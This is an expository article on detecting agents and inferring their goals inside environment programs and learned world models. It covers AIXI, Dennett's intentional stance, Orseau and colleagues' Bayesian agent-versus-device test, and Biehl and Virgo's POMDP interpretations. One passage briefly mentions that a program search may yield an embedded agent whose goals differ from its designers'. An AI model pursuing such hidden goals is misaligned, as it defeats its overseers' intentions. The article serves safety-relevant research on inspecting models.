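# How to recognize an agent inside an environment program or a learned world model

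## The problem of finding an agent in a program

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that takes in information and chooses its outputs to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People, animals and chess computers are the usual examples. Most theories of agents assume that the agent has already been distinguished from its environment, and describe how the two interact. The problem of recognizing an agent starts instead with a complete description of a world in which the agent and environment are not marked. This description may be a computer program or a model that a machine has learned from data. The problem is to find which parts of that world pursue goals and what the goals are.

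### Environment programs and AIXI's interface

An environment program is a computable hypothesis about the world, written as a program that generates or predicts everything that happens in it. It may be a simulation of physics, or two lines that print the same digit for ever. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from 1964, makes predictions from all such programs at once. Take a universal computer U, the reference machine, which can run any program. The Solomonoff mixture gives a string of observations x the probability

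M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print something beginning with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (Programs that only tack unread bits onto one already in the sum do not count again.) Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a second form, equal to this one up to a constant factor: a weighted sum of the probabilities that each separate hypothesis gives to x. The weights follow a simplicity prior. A hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long, its description length, gets a weight of about 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves it.

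Suppose the observations so far are 0101010101. A 20-bit program that alternates forever fits them, and so does a 30-bit program that alternates for ten digits and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has 2^10 times the weight, so between these two the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next digit is 0. The lengths depend on the choice of U, but the prior matters less as data come in. If some program of length ℓ describes the world correctly, the mixture's total prediction loss over all time exceeds that program's by at most ℓ bits. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) derives this bound for a close variant of the mixture.

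AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, uses such a mixture to choose its actions. The environment programs in the mixture take a second input, the agent's actions. At step t the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward. The mixture gives the percepts e_1 to e_t the probability Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p that print them when they read the actions a_1 to a_t. Each program must print e_t before it reads any action after a_t. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the mixture.

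Those two channels are AIXI's interface, and AIXI never has to discover them because the format of its hypotheses fixes the boundary between agent and world before any data arrive. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason, and compare it to a person who plays a video game through a screen and some buttons. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of more realistic agents, uses two characters to make the same point. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, while Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff as everything else in it. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, and a large enough world may contain other copies of her, which makes the channels even harder to define.

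Other agents inside an environment program are all in Emmy's position, but there is a limit on their power. AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class of worlds that AIXI considers, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. An environment program can contain computable agents, including any person or robot that a computer could in principle simulate.

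### A grid with a chess player in it

John Conway's Game of Life makes a convenient environment program, because all of its physics fits in a few lines. The world is a grid of square cells, each ON or OFF, and all cells update together at every tick:

```
for each cell, count how many of its 8 neighbours are ON
    count = 2:        the cell keeps its state
    count = 3:        the cell turns ON
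    any other count:  the cell turns OFF
```

A starting grid completes the program. It has variables only for cells, but larger patterns appear when it runs. The best known is the glider, a shape of five ON cells. Four ticks later, the same shape is one cell further down and one further right, and it includes only one of the original five cells. People who watch Life say that the glider moved, although no cell in the program moves.

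Mathematicians have proved that one can build a universal computer out of gliders and similar parts, and a universal computer can play chess. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks the reader to imagine such a machine playing chess against itself on the Life grid. He cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine of this kind would cover about 10^13 cells, which would need a screen three kilometres across at one millimetre per cell. The program would still have the same rule, and the starting grid would be a very long list of ONs and OFFs. Neither would include a label identifying a chess player or showing whether the pattern holds one player or two.

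To use this program as a hypothesis, AIXI would need to add a few lines specifying which cells its actions overwrite and which cells its percepts are read from. These lines are a bridge rule, which ties the state of a world to one observer's data. They mark only AIXI's own interface, not the chess player's. The chess player's moves are streams of gliders, and someone would call them outputs only after deciding which streams stand for which moves.

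### Why anyone wants a test

One practical reason to look for agents in a program is that a machine meant to serve people's preferences may first have to learn how the world works, and only then look for the people and their preferences in what it has learned. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a design with these two stages. The first stage only observes. It picks the model q that maximizes the product of q's prior weight and the probability of the recorded history given q. Simpler surrogate agents, one for each person, converse with people to provide interactions for it to record. The second stage acts, and takes its utility function (a function that gives higher numbers to more preferred outcomes) from the people inside the learned model. It asks each modelled person to rate a possible stretch of their life between 0 and 1. Because the model is probabilistic,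 the stage averages each person's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a modelled person who says 0.8 with probability 3/4 and 0.4 with probability 1/4 contributes 0.7. The stage then averages these values over all the people.

Hibbard's designers give the machine a list of people, each with a conversation channel that existed before the model did, so the machine does not have to find them in the model. He writes that humans do not know how to recognize human behaviour in the model's internal workings. This workaround reaches only people who can answer questions, so for small children the machine asks the modelled parents. It also relies on what people report. Hibbard himself describes experiments in which men picked one of two photographs, were handed the other by sleight of hand, and readily explained a choice they had not made. He takes this as evidence against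 asking people to write down their values and hopes, perhaps rightly, that ratings of a great many particular histories will do better. A test that located a person in the model and worked out their goals from there would not need the list or the person's answers.

*Embedded Agency* gives another reason to look for agents in programs. A search through a rich enough space of programs can find one that is itself an agent, with goals that differ from those of whoever ran the search. Anyone worried about this would want to inspect the program before using it.

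### Choosing a candidate and scoring it

Such a test has to select a part of the program as a candidate agent and specify its boundary and interface. It also has to score how well the candidate's inputs and outputs fit the hypothesis that it has a goal, and determine which goal fits best.

Most proposals only give a way to score a candidate agent, not a way to choose one. Orseau and colleagues, for example, simplify the problem by assuming "a clearly identified system" that receives inputs and returns outputs at discrete time steps. This is a reasonable place to start, since scoring is hard enough, but choosing the candidate is also a substantial problem. A ten-by-ten patch of cells in the Game of Life has 2^100 subsets, about 10^30, at a single tick, and a candidate like the glider occupies different cells at different ticks, so the number of options is far larger. For each one, someone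 must still decide which events count as inputs and which as outputs. Wyeth and Hutter describe a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that assumes far less. In it, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is very useful.

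### Dennett's stances and real patterns

Several of the formal scoring rules start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's question of what makes it right to describe a thing as having beliefs and desires. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) answers in terms of prediction, with a chess computer as the example. A repairman takes the physical stance, predicting what the computer will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. A programmer who wants to redesign it takes the design stance, predicting what it will do by assuming that each part will do its job. The computer is too complicated for its opponent to use either method, so he takes the intentional stance, treating it as a rational player that wants to win and working out its best move.

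The obvious worry about the intentional stance is that it applies too easily. Dennett (1981) raises this worry in *True Believers*, using the lectern in his lecture hall as an example. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that this account predicts nothing new, because everybody already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match. The stance does help predict a chess computer's play, since it narrows dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

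Dennett responds to a harder objection, that all this reflects the limits of the observer. He imagines Martians who can predict every particle on Wall Street by physics alone and don't need to attribute beliefs to anyone. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors in countless ways, using different finger movements or vibrations of the vocal cords, with about the same effect on the market. Dennett thinks the Martians would compute each case correctly but never notice what the cases have in common. On this view, how well the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though observers are free to choose whether to take it.

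Dennett's "Real Patterns" proposes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. His examples are frames of 900 black and white dots, all made from the same five black bars with different amounts of random noise. Transmitting a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A nearly clean frame has a shorter description, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except at dots 57, 88, ...". Naming one dot takes about ten bits, so once about a tenth of the dots are wrong, the list of exceptions is longer than the whole frame. A more efficient code can still describe a frame with a quarter of its dots flipped in roughly 730 bits. When half are flipped, no code saves anything, so by this test the pattern is gone.

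Dennett then applies the idea to the chess player on the Life grid, where "compression" can mean either a shorter description or less calculation. The shortest exact description of everything that happens on the grid is roughly the program itself, which consists of the update rule and the starting grid. Describing the patterns in terms of queens and checkmates does not shorten it. The intentional stance saves calculation, because one works out White's best move instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. A test that looks at the whole program and counts only bits will therefore find no advantage in treating the chess player as an agent. The test has to count running time too, or else set aside the rest of the grid and look for the shortest description of the candidate's own outputs. The second option needs an interface, and Dennett simply assumes one. He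 says the predictions begin once somebody has chosen a scheme that specifies which configurations count as which symbols.

Dennett also accepts that there may be no single right interpretation. One observer can bet on a simple pattern and expect many errors while another bets on a complicated pattern and expects few, and both can get rich. Two interpretations of the same person can likewise disagree about important cases while each predicts well over the long run, and he holds that no deeper fact then decides between them. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism this leaves, and suggests measuring the complexity of the interpretation instead, so that a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation. This measure is attractive for choosing candidates because an interpretation that reads a chess game into a random grid would have to encode the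 game itself, so its program would be long.

### A stone, a thermostat and a trained network

Orseau and colleagues take three objects from Dennett that are useful test cases for any scoring rule. They give an informal verdict on each before calculating anything.

The first example is a falling stone. Newton's laws give its path directly, so the stone looks like a device, a system best described by how its outputs depend on its inputs, without mentioning a goal. If we said instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola and not some other path.

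A thermostat is a borderline case. It can be described as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, heat") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"), and the two descriptions are about equally simple. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett requires a goal to show what otherwise different behaviors have in common. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and only the goal connects them. The thermostat fails this test because one small mechanism explains everything it does. Dennett adds that the same control mechanism, connected to other equipment, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the mechanism alone cannot establish that the goal concerns temperature. The description also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the boundary encloses the whole heated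 house, the input is the weather outside and the output is, at best, a fuel bill.

The last object is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, after training. This fixed neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move. It plays at a high level even without the tree search that the full program adds. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short, and Orseau and colleagues conclude that the network strongly invites the intentional stance. But the network no longer learns, and it does not try out moves in advance, so a test that scores behaviour and a test that looks for planning or learning inside the machine could easily give different results.

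## Agents and devices: comparing two descriptions by Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues turn their informal judgments about the stone, the thermostat and the go network into a calculation. They take a record of everything a system received and did, and work out how probable its behaviour would be if it were a device and if it were an agent with some goal. They then use Bayes' rule to turn these two probabilities into a probability that the system is an agent.

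### Two mixtures and a posterior

At each step t the system receives an input x_t and returns an output y_t. A device d is a rule that gives a probability to every possible next output, given the inputs and outputs so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the outputs that actually occurred gives d(y | x), the likelihood of the record under that rule. Nobody knows in advance which rule the system follows, so Orseau and colleagues average over a whole class of rules:

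M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

The weights w_d are the prior and add up to 1. The paper presents devices as a formal version of Dennett's physical stance. But a rule such as "when facing a wall, turn" isn't about atoms and seems closer to the design stance, which the paper sets aside.

The agent side takes more work, because we can't predict behaviour from a goal until we work out what a system with that goal would do. The method comes from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from observed behaviour, a reward function that would explain it. The Bayesian version starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on the behaviour to get a posterior. Orseau and colleagues need the total probability of the behaviour,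 not the best-fitting reward, so they sum over all the goals.

Take one utility function u, which gives every history a number between 0 and 1, and a model of the environment, which gives the probabilities of the next input. With a discount factor, which makes later utility count for less, these determine the expected total utility of every action, and so a set of best actions at each step. A perfectly rational agent would always choose from that set. The model agent does so with probability 1 − ε and takes some other action with probability ε, choosing evenly where there are several. The error rate ε is unknown too. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the average over ε has an exact form. For a record of T steps in which the system took a best action k times,

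π_u(y | x) = A · B / ((T + 1) · C(T, k))

C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. A is the product of 1/(number of best actions) over the k steps with a best action, and B is the product of 1/(number of other actions) over the remaining steps. The agent mixture is then

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

Suppose there are four possible moves and only one is best at each step. A system that makes the best move all ten times gets a likelihood of 1/11. With one mistake it gets 1/11 × 1/10 × 1/3, or 1/330. Random guessing would produce any particular ten moves with probability 1/4^10, less than one in a million, so one mistake does little to weaken the case for a goal. If every outcome satisfies the goal equally well, all four moves are equally good, so the model agent picks among them evenly and the prediction is no better than guessing.

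Both mixtures get a prior probability of one half, which gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The odds that the system is an agent are therefore M_g to M_d. Each goal's share of M_g is the probability of that goal, given that the system is an agent.

### Six runs through a maze

The experiments use a grid with walls, four coloured balloons in fixed places and a triangle that moves up, down, left or right. Orseau and colleagues choose routes for the triangle and score each one. The agent mixture gives equal weight to four goals, one for each balloon. The device rules can depend on the triangle's last move and on what is directly ahead of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons). There are therefore 24 contexts and 4^24 deterministic rules, more than 10^14.

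The device mixture also allows for chance, and in effect it estimates the probability of each move from counts. If a context has come up n times before and the triangle made a particular move k of those times, that move gets probability (k + 1)/(n + 4). Suppose the triangle circles through four contexts and always makes the same move in each. In any one context, that move has probability 1/4 the first time, 2/5 the second, 3/6 the third and so on. Over 25 steps the product is about e^(−18.1). The paper reports the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so this run would score 18.1, and lower scores mean better predictions. The actual circling run scored 18.01.

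| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Odds implied by the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, 290 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device, 110 billion to 1 |
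| Made 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, 12 to 1 |
| Changed goals halfway, scored against agents with one fixed goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | device, 1 trillion to 1 |
| The same run, scored against agents that may change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, 700 trillion to 1 |

For the straight run, 18.16 minus 11.31 is 6.85. Since e^6.85 is about 944, the odds are 944 to 1 in favor of an agent, a probability of 944/945, or 0.999. For the wall-following run, the paper gives a log posterior of 17.24, which doesn't match its own likelihoods. The likelihoods differ by 25.46, and the odds in the table use that difference, but either figure strongly favors the device.

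The slow route to the blue balloon gets much higher odds than the straight run to the magenta one because it is longer and so provides more evidence, even though the straight run looks more purposeful. The posterior therefore measures how sure one should be that the system is an agent of this kind, but it is a poor measure of how strongly the system pursues its goal.

The random run also shows that a description can get a high posterior probability without being a good description. A rule that gave each move probability 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which beats both mixtures. Yet the posterior is 92% for a device, because the calculation divides all the probability between only two options.

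In the goal-switching run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns back before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the triangle were an agent with a single fixed goal, half of this route would be a long string of mistakes. Orseau and colleagues therefore add a switching prior, under which an agent may drop its current goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). This lowers the score of an agent that never switches by at most ln(t + 1), which is a little under 5 after 100 steps. With the same route and the same devices, the odds change from a trillion to one in favor of a device to 700 trillion to one in favor of an agent. The verdict on wall-following might also change to an agent if the list of goals included avoiding walls. Orseau and colleagues remark that one could say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but this goal isn't among the four on the list.

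The choice of device class matters just as much. The devices receive only the cell ahead as input, while the agents plan with a map and know where they are. A device that also received its position could have stored the route. The prior over devices also doesn't favor going straight. By the same formulas, a ball that rolls 100 cells down an empty corridor to a balloon gets a likelihood of about 1/177,000 as a device and at least 1/404 as an agent. This favors the agent description by more than 400 to 1, the opposite of the informal verdict on the stone. The experiments show that the calculation works with sensible classes of hypotheses, but not that the classes can be chosen without care.

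### What universal priors do to the odds

Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing the hand-chosen classes with a simplicity prior over all computable devices and another over all computable utility functions. This removes the arbitrary lists, but it also lets each kind of description imitate the other.

In the simplest case, devices are deterministic and give an output for every history, while agents never make mistakes and break ties by a fixed rule. Each device d has weight 2^(−ℓ(d)) and each goal u has weight 2^(−ℓ(u)), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. We also assume that some program can compute an agent's actions from the code of its utility function.

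Such a program is an interpreter for agents. If it is c₁ bits long, combining it with the code for u gives a device of ℓ(u) + c₁ bits that behaves exactly as the agent would. So for every agent there is a device that behaves identically and has 2^(−c₁) times the agent's weight, which means M_d is at least 2^(−c₁) · M_g.

The imitation also works in reverse. For any device d, define a utility function u_d that pays 1 whenever the latest output is the one d would have given, and 0 otherwise. The only optimal policy is to do exactly what d does. The code for u_d is the code for d plus some c₂ bits to make the comparison, so M_g is at least 2^(−c₂) · M_d. Putting the two together,

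2^(−c₂) ≤ M_g / M_d ≤ 2^(c₁)

The odds stay between these limits however long the record grows, and the limits depend only on the reference machine. In the maze, by contrast, more circling would keep raising the odds in favour of a device, without limit. The informal argument about AlphaGo's network is also no longer convincing, because a short device program can search the game for a winning move and play it.

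The limits may still be far apart. With c₁ at 200 bits, the odds for an agent could in principle reach 2^200 to 1. But the theory also allows a reference machine with a planner among its basic instructions, which would reduce c₁ to a few bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can matter. It constructs a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy, unless AIXI expects very little reward from following it. The prior gives most of its weight to a world in which the first departure from the policy means zero reward forever.

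The assumption that a program can compute the agent's choices doesn't always hold. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that in a known, computable environment some near-optimal policy is always computable. An exactly optimal one may not be, because a program can run forever without finding out whether two actions are exactly tied. The interpreter therefore exists if the agents settle for near-optimal actions, or if the planning horizon is finite and all the numbers are exact fractions. The most general version in Orseau and colleagues leads to agents that are copies of AIXI, and for these the interpreter doesn't exist, because even a near-optimal AIXI is not computable. Averaging over an unknown error rate reduces a faultless agent's likelihood by a factor of T + 1, so the lower limit falls slowly as the record grows, unless the prior reserves a fixed share for an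 error rate of zero.

Simon McGregor, listed as McGregor McGill on the 2018 paper, later proved a related result with timorl and Virgo in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024). They describe a goal as an imagined world with a success signal, and an agent as a system that maximizes the chance of at least one success. They prove that every deterministic policy is the unique optimum for some such world, for example one in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. They also prove that a policy that randomizes is never the unique optimum, which is why the two-sided limit above covers only deterministic devices.

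McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense" a no-go theorem, and cite the 2018 approach as one that would have to overcome it. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. This doubt seems too strong. The theorem shows that a suitable goal exists for every deterministic policy, and they admit that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another, whereas the Bayesian test also takes into account how simple the goal is. But simplicity doesn't help enough, because the contrived goal is never more than c₂ bits longer than the shortest description of the behaviour.

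Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reach a similar conclusion about people. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. Even when the behaviour is perfectly known, one of the simplest splits pairs a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

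In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet at poker against Bob. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she wants Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and has judged from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. Her call fits both explanations. Orseau and colleagues avoid the complete reversal by assuming that agents are roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, and argue that we can never derive it from observation alone. They add that people's mistakes are systematic, so a model that treats mistakes as random will go wrong when someone repeats the same one.

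This is a serious problem for a test that is supposed to find out what an agent wants. Suppose a system really does pursue a short goal u. The interpreter turns u into a device of ℓ(u) + c₁ bits, and the contrived goal that rewards imitating this device has at most ℓ(u) + c₁ + c₂ bits. Both goals predict the behaviour perfectly, so no further observation changes the odds between them. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the system, because u might be to reach a balloon, while the contrived goal is only to make the same moves.

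### Charging for running time

The interpreter has a weakness, which is that it has to do the planning. Orseau and colleagues therefore propose a speed prior for the devices. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the idea in 2002, as a simplicity prior that also charges for computation. In the version of Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, a program p that takes t steps to print the data has weight

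2^(−ℓ(p)) / t

Doubling a program's running time therefore lowers its prior weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Unlike Solomonoff's mixture, this prior is computable, though not in polynomial time. If a fast deterministic program generates a sequence, the number of mistakes made in predicting it with this prior grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length.

Suppose an interpreter plans 30 moves ahead, with four possible moves at each step, by trying every sequence. It has to check 4^30 = 2^60 sequences, which adds 60 bits to the device's penalty under the speed prior. In a small maze the penalty is much lower, because a better method can work backwards from the balloon, cell by cell. That might take ten thousand operations, which adds about 13 bits. The speed prior is most useful where planning is hard, as in Go.

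It also creates a new problem, which Orseau and colleagues point out. Agents aren't penalized for the computation their planning takes. The goal u_d, which rewards imitating device d, has no running time to penalize, while d is penalized for every step of its computation. A device needs at least T steps to produce T outputs, so in the simple case above the odds for an agent are at least T · 2^(−c₂), which grows without limit as T increases. If c₂ is 20 bits, then after about a million outputs every system, including the stone, is more likely to be an agent than a device.

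The paper's suggested repair is to square the goals' weights, so that a goal gets 2^(−2ℓ(u)). How much this helps depends on which speed prior the devices have. Suppose a device takes 100 bits and a goal that imitates it takes 120. With Filan and colleagues' prior, the device starts 140 bits ahead (240 against 100), and no real computation will run for the 2^140 steps needed to close the gap. But Filan and colleagues also show that Schmidhuber's original prior already doubles the program length, up to a constant factor. With that prior, the lead is only 40 bits (240 against 200), and about 10^12 steps would close it. The repair also penalizes genuine goals. A goal that takes 1,000 bits to state is penalized by another 1,000, so the repair most affects agents with complicated goals, presumably including people.

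Penalizing both descriptions for their running time would be fairer, but it brings back the earlier difficulty with contrived explanations. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a planner that can read the reward function's source code. Such a planner can detect a reward of the form "1 for doing what this program does" and run the program instead of comparing every action. The contrived explanation then runs almost as fast as the program itself.

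Another solution is to restrict what goals may be about. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that any measure of goal-directedness must guard against goals that merely fit the behaviour. They do this by allowing only goals about states of the world that exclude the system's actions. Limiting goals to the four balloons has the same effect in the maze, but those goals were chosen by hand. A general method would need a principle for deciding which features of the world a goal may mention.

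### Small choices and a rock in a pipe

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, read the 2018 proposal as a claim that an agent's behaviour compresses well given its objective. They raise two objections. First, if a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between two options, every policy already has a very short description, so knowing the goal cannot shorten it. Second, a test based only on a system's behaviour may count accidents as agency. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and so is optimal for reducing the flow of water.

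The objection about small choices is correct. A system with one binary input and one binary output, such as a simple thermostat, has only four deterministic rules: always 0, always 1, copy the input, or reverse it. If each has a prior weight of 1/4, the device mixture gives any deterministic record a likelihood of at least 1/4. The agent mixture's likelihood can't exceed 1, so the odds for an agent never rise above 4 to 1, even after a million observations.

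Whether this is a fault depends on the test's purpose. If the test is meant to measure evidence, the result seems right, since behaviour this simple fits either description. MacDermott and colleagues similarly note that, with their own measure, a larger decision problem offers more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. Observing more varied situations would help, but repeating the same choice does not. Kenton and colleagues want a definite answer even for a mouse that can only go left or right. They get it by asking whether the mouse would choose differently if its choices had different effects.

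The Bayesian test can handle the rock because it compares how well a goal and a plain rule predict the rock's behaviour, so being optimal for some goal is not enough to make the rock an agent. "Stay put" is a very short rule, while "reduce the flow through this pipe" needs a description of the pipe and the water. With a reasonable simplicity prior over devices, the rock is therefore classified as a device, much like Dennett's lectern. This requires a device class in which staying put has a high prior probability. The maze's devices would have to learn it from counts, so if "block the pipe" were on the list of goals, a rock that stayed still for 100 steps would do as badly as the rolling ball.

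*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the related example of a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so nobody can distinguish its best effort from no effort. In the Bayesian calculation, if a system has only one possible output, that output has a likelihood of 1 under both descriptions, so the probability that the system is an agent stays at its prior of one half.

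The worry about accidents is more serious when the accident is complicated. A long table of chess replies might, through luck in the printing, contain winning moves throughout. The test would count it as an agent. That is a reasonable guess, because such luck is far rarer than chess players are, but it would be wrong here by Kenton and colleagues' standard, which requires that the system act for reasons. A record of the moves can't show whether the system meets that standard, because a real player could have produced the same record.

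Orseau and colleagues can accept much of this, because they never offered an objective test. Their subtitle is "A Relative Definition of Agency", and the probability they compute depends on the observer's prior and background knowledge. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame of reference, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness only show how well a formal model fits a system. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work to be done. Relativity is easier to accept for priors than for classes of goals, because observers with different priors will often come to agree as evidence accumulates, while observers with different classes of goals may never agree, as the goal-switching run shows.

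### A clearly identified system

These calculations all start from a list of inputs and outputs. In the maze, Orseau and colleagues chose the triangle as the system, four moves as its outputs, and devices that could see one cell ahead. An environment program comes with no such list, and each way of drawing the boundary around the system gives a different record of inputs and outputs, and so a different posterior.

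Trying every possible boundary and keeping the best-scoring one would be unreliable, because a large enough search will find good scores by luck. A fair search has to divide its prior among all the candidates. If the 2^100 subsets of a ten-by-ten patch of the Game of Life have equal prior probability, each has a penalty of 100 bits. That is about 69 on the logarithmic scale of the maze experiments, more than the largest margin for an agent in those experiments, which was 34.

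## Reading beliefs and goals into a machine's internal states

Orseau and colleagues compare how well two descriptions predict a system. Other researchers check only whether the agent description is consistent with the system. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that an observer already knows how the system works inside. The observer then tries to assign a belief to each internal state and a goal to the whole system. The attempt succeeds if the states change as those beliefs should change and every output is the best one for the goal.

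### Beliefs, hidden states and rewards

The system in this proposal is a stochastic Moore machine, which has a set of internal states, a set of inputs and a set of outputs. When the machine is in state m and receives input i, it moves to state m' with probability μ(m' | i, m). Its output ω(m) is determined by its current state alone. Biehl and Virgo chose this format because it is general enough to describe the digital computers that control most artificial agents.

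The goal comes from a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of decisions made with incomplete information. The world has a hidden state h. When the decision maker takes action a, the world moves to a new state h' and produces a sensor value s, with probability κ(h', s | h, a). The action also earns a reward r(h, a). The decision maker aims to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

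Since the decision maker can't see h, it works with a belief b, which gives a probability to each hidden state. After action a and sensor value s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b'(h') = Σ κ(h', s | h, a) · b(h) / P(s | b, a)

where the sum runs over h, and P(s | b, a) is the total probability of seeing s. An optimal policy π* then gives a best action for every belief. It takes into account both the immediate reward and the beliefs that the action will lead to.

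To connect the machine to a POMDP, Biehl and Virgo use an interpretation map ψ, which assigns a belief ψ(m) to each internal state m. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, had introduced such maps for machines without goals. The machine's inputs serve as the sensor values and its outputs as the actions. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

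- Whenever the machine can move from m to m' on input i, ψ(m') is the belief that Bayes' rule produces from ψ(m), the output ω(m) and the input i.
- In every state, ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

The one exception is when an input arrives that the interpretation gave zero probability. Bayes' rule is then undefined, so the machine may move to any state.

The hidden states and rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives the rewards. Its real surroundings need not resemble the POMDP, so an interpretation can be consistent even if the beliefs it assigns are false. Biehl and Virgo use "agent" for the machine and the POMDP together, so the machine alone is neither an agent nor a non-agent.

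### A counter that guesses

One machine in the 2021 paper is small enough to check by hand. Its internal state is an integer k, which starts at 0. Each input is either +1 or −1, and the machine adds it to k.

Suppose the inputs come from flips of a hidden coin, which is one of two kinds. A plus coin gives +1 three quarters of the time, and a minus coin gives +1 one quarter of the time. The interpretation map assigns to state k the belief that the coin is a plus coin with probability

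3^k / (1 + 3^k)

The probability of a plus coin is 1/2 in state 0, 3/4 in state 1 and 9/10 in state 2. We can check the move from state 1 to state 2 by multiplying each coin's probability by its chance of giving +1. The plus coin gets 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 and the minus coin gets 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the new probability of a plus coin is 9/10, as required. If the input is −1 instead, both products are 3/16 and the probability returns to 1/2, the belief for state 0. In general, each +1 triples the odds of a plus coin and each −1 divides them by three, just as 3^k triples or is divided by three when k goes up or down by one.

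This machine has no outputs, so let it return "plus" when k is 0 or more and "minus" otherwise. Let the reward be 1 for naming the coin correctly and 0 otherwise. The guesses don't affect the coin or the flips, so the best policy is to name the more probable coin. The machine does this in every state (in state 0 both answers are equally good), so it meets both conditions.

Biehl and Virgo give an example in which actions do affect the hidden state, based on a problem that the operations researcher E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state m is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. From m = 0, input 1 sends the machine to 1/4. The action taken at m = 0 makes the two hidden states equally likely, and input 1 then has probability 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2, so Bayes' rule gives (1/5) / (1/5 + 3/5) = 1/4.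 The printed rewards don't fit the outputs. At m = 1, the machine returns output 2, which earns nothing immediately and gains little more than 1 in later rewards, while output 1 would earn 4 immediately. This looks like a copying error, and it doesn't affect the definition.

### How many interpretations one machine admits

The two-coin interpretation of the counter is one of many. If the coins favour their own side nine times in ten, the odds in state k are 9^k instead of 3^k, and every update still follows Bayes' rule. So state 1 may stand for 75% or 90% confidence.

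The goal is just as uncertain. Suppose that correctly naming a minus coin earns 1 and correctly naming a plus coin earns x. The counter's outputs are optimal for any x from 1 to 3 with the original coins, and for any x from 1 to 9 with the more biased coins. No experiment on the counter could narrow down the goal, because the machine is the same in all these cases.

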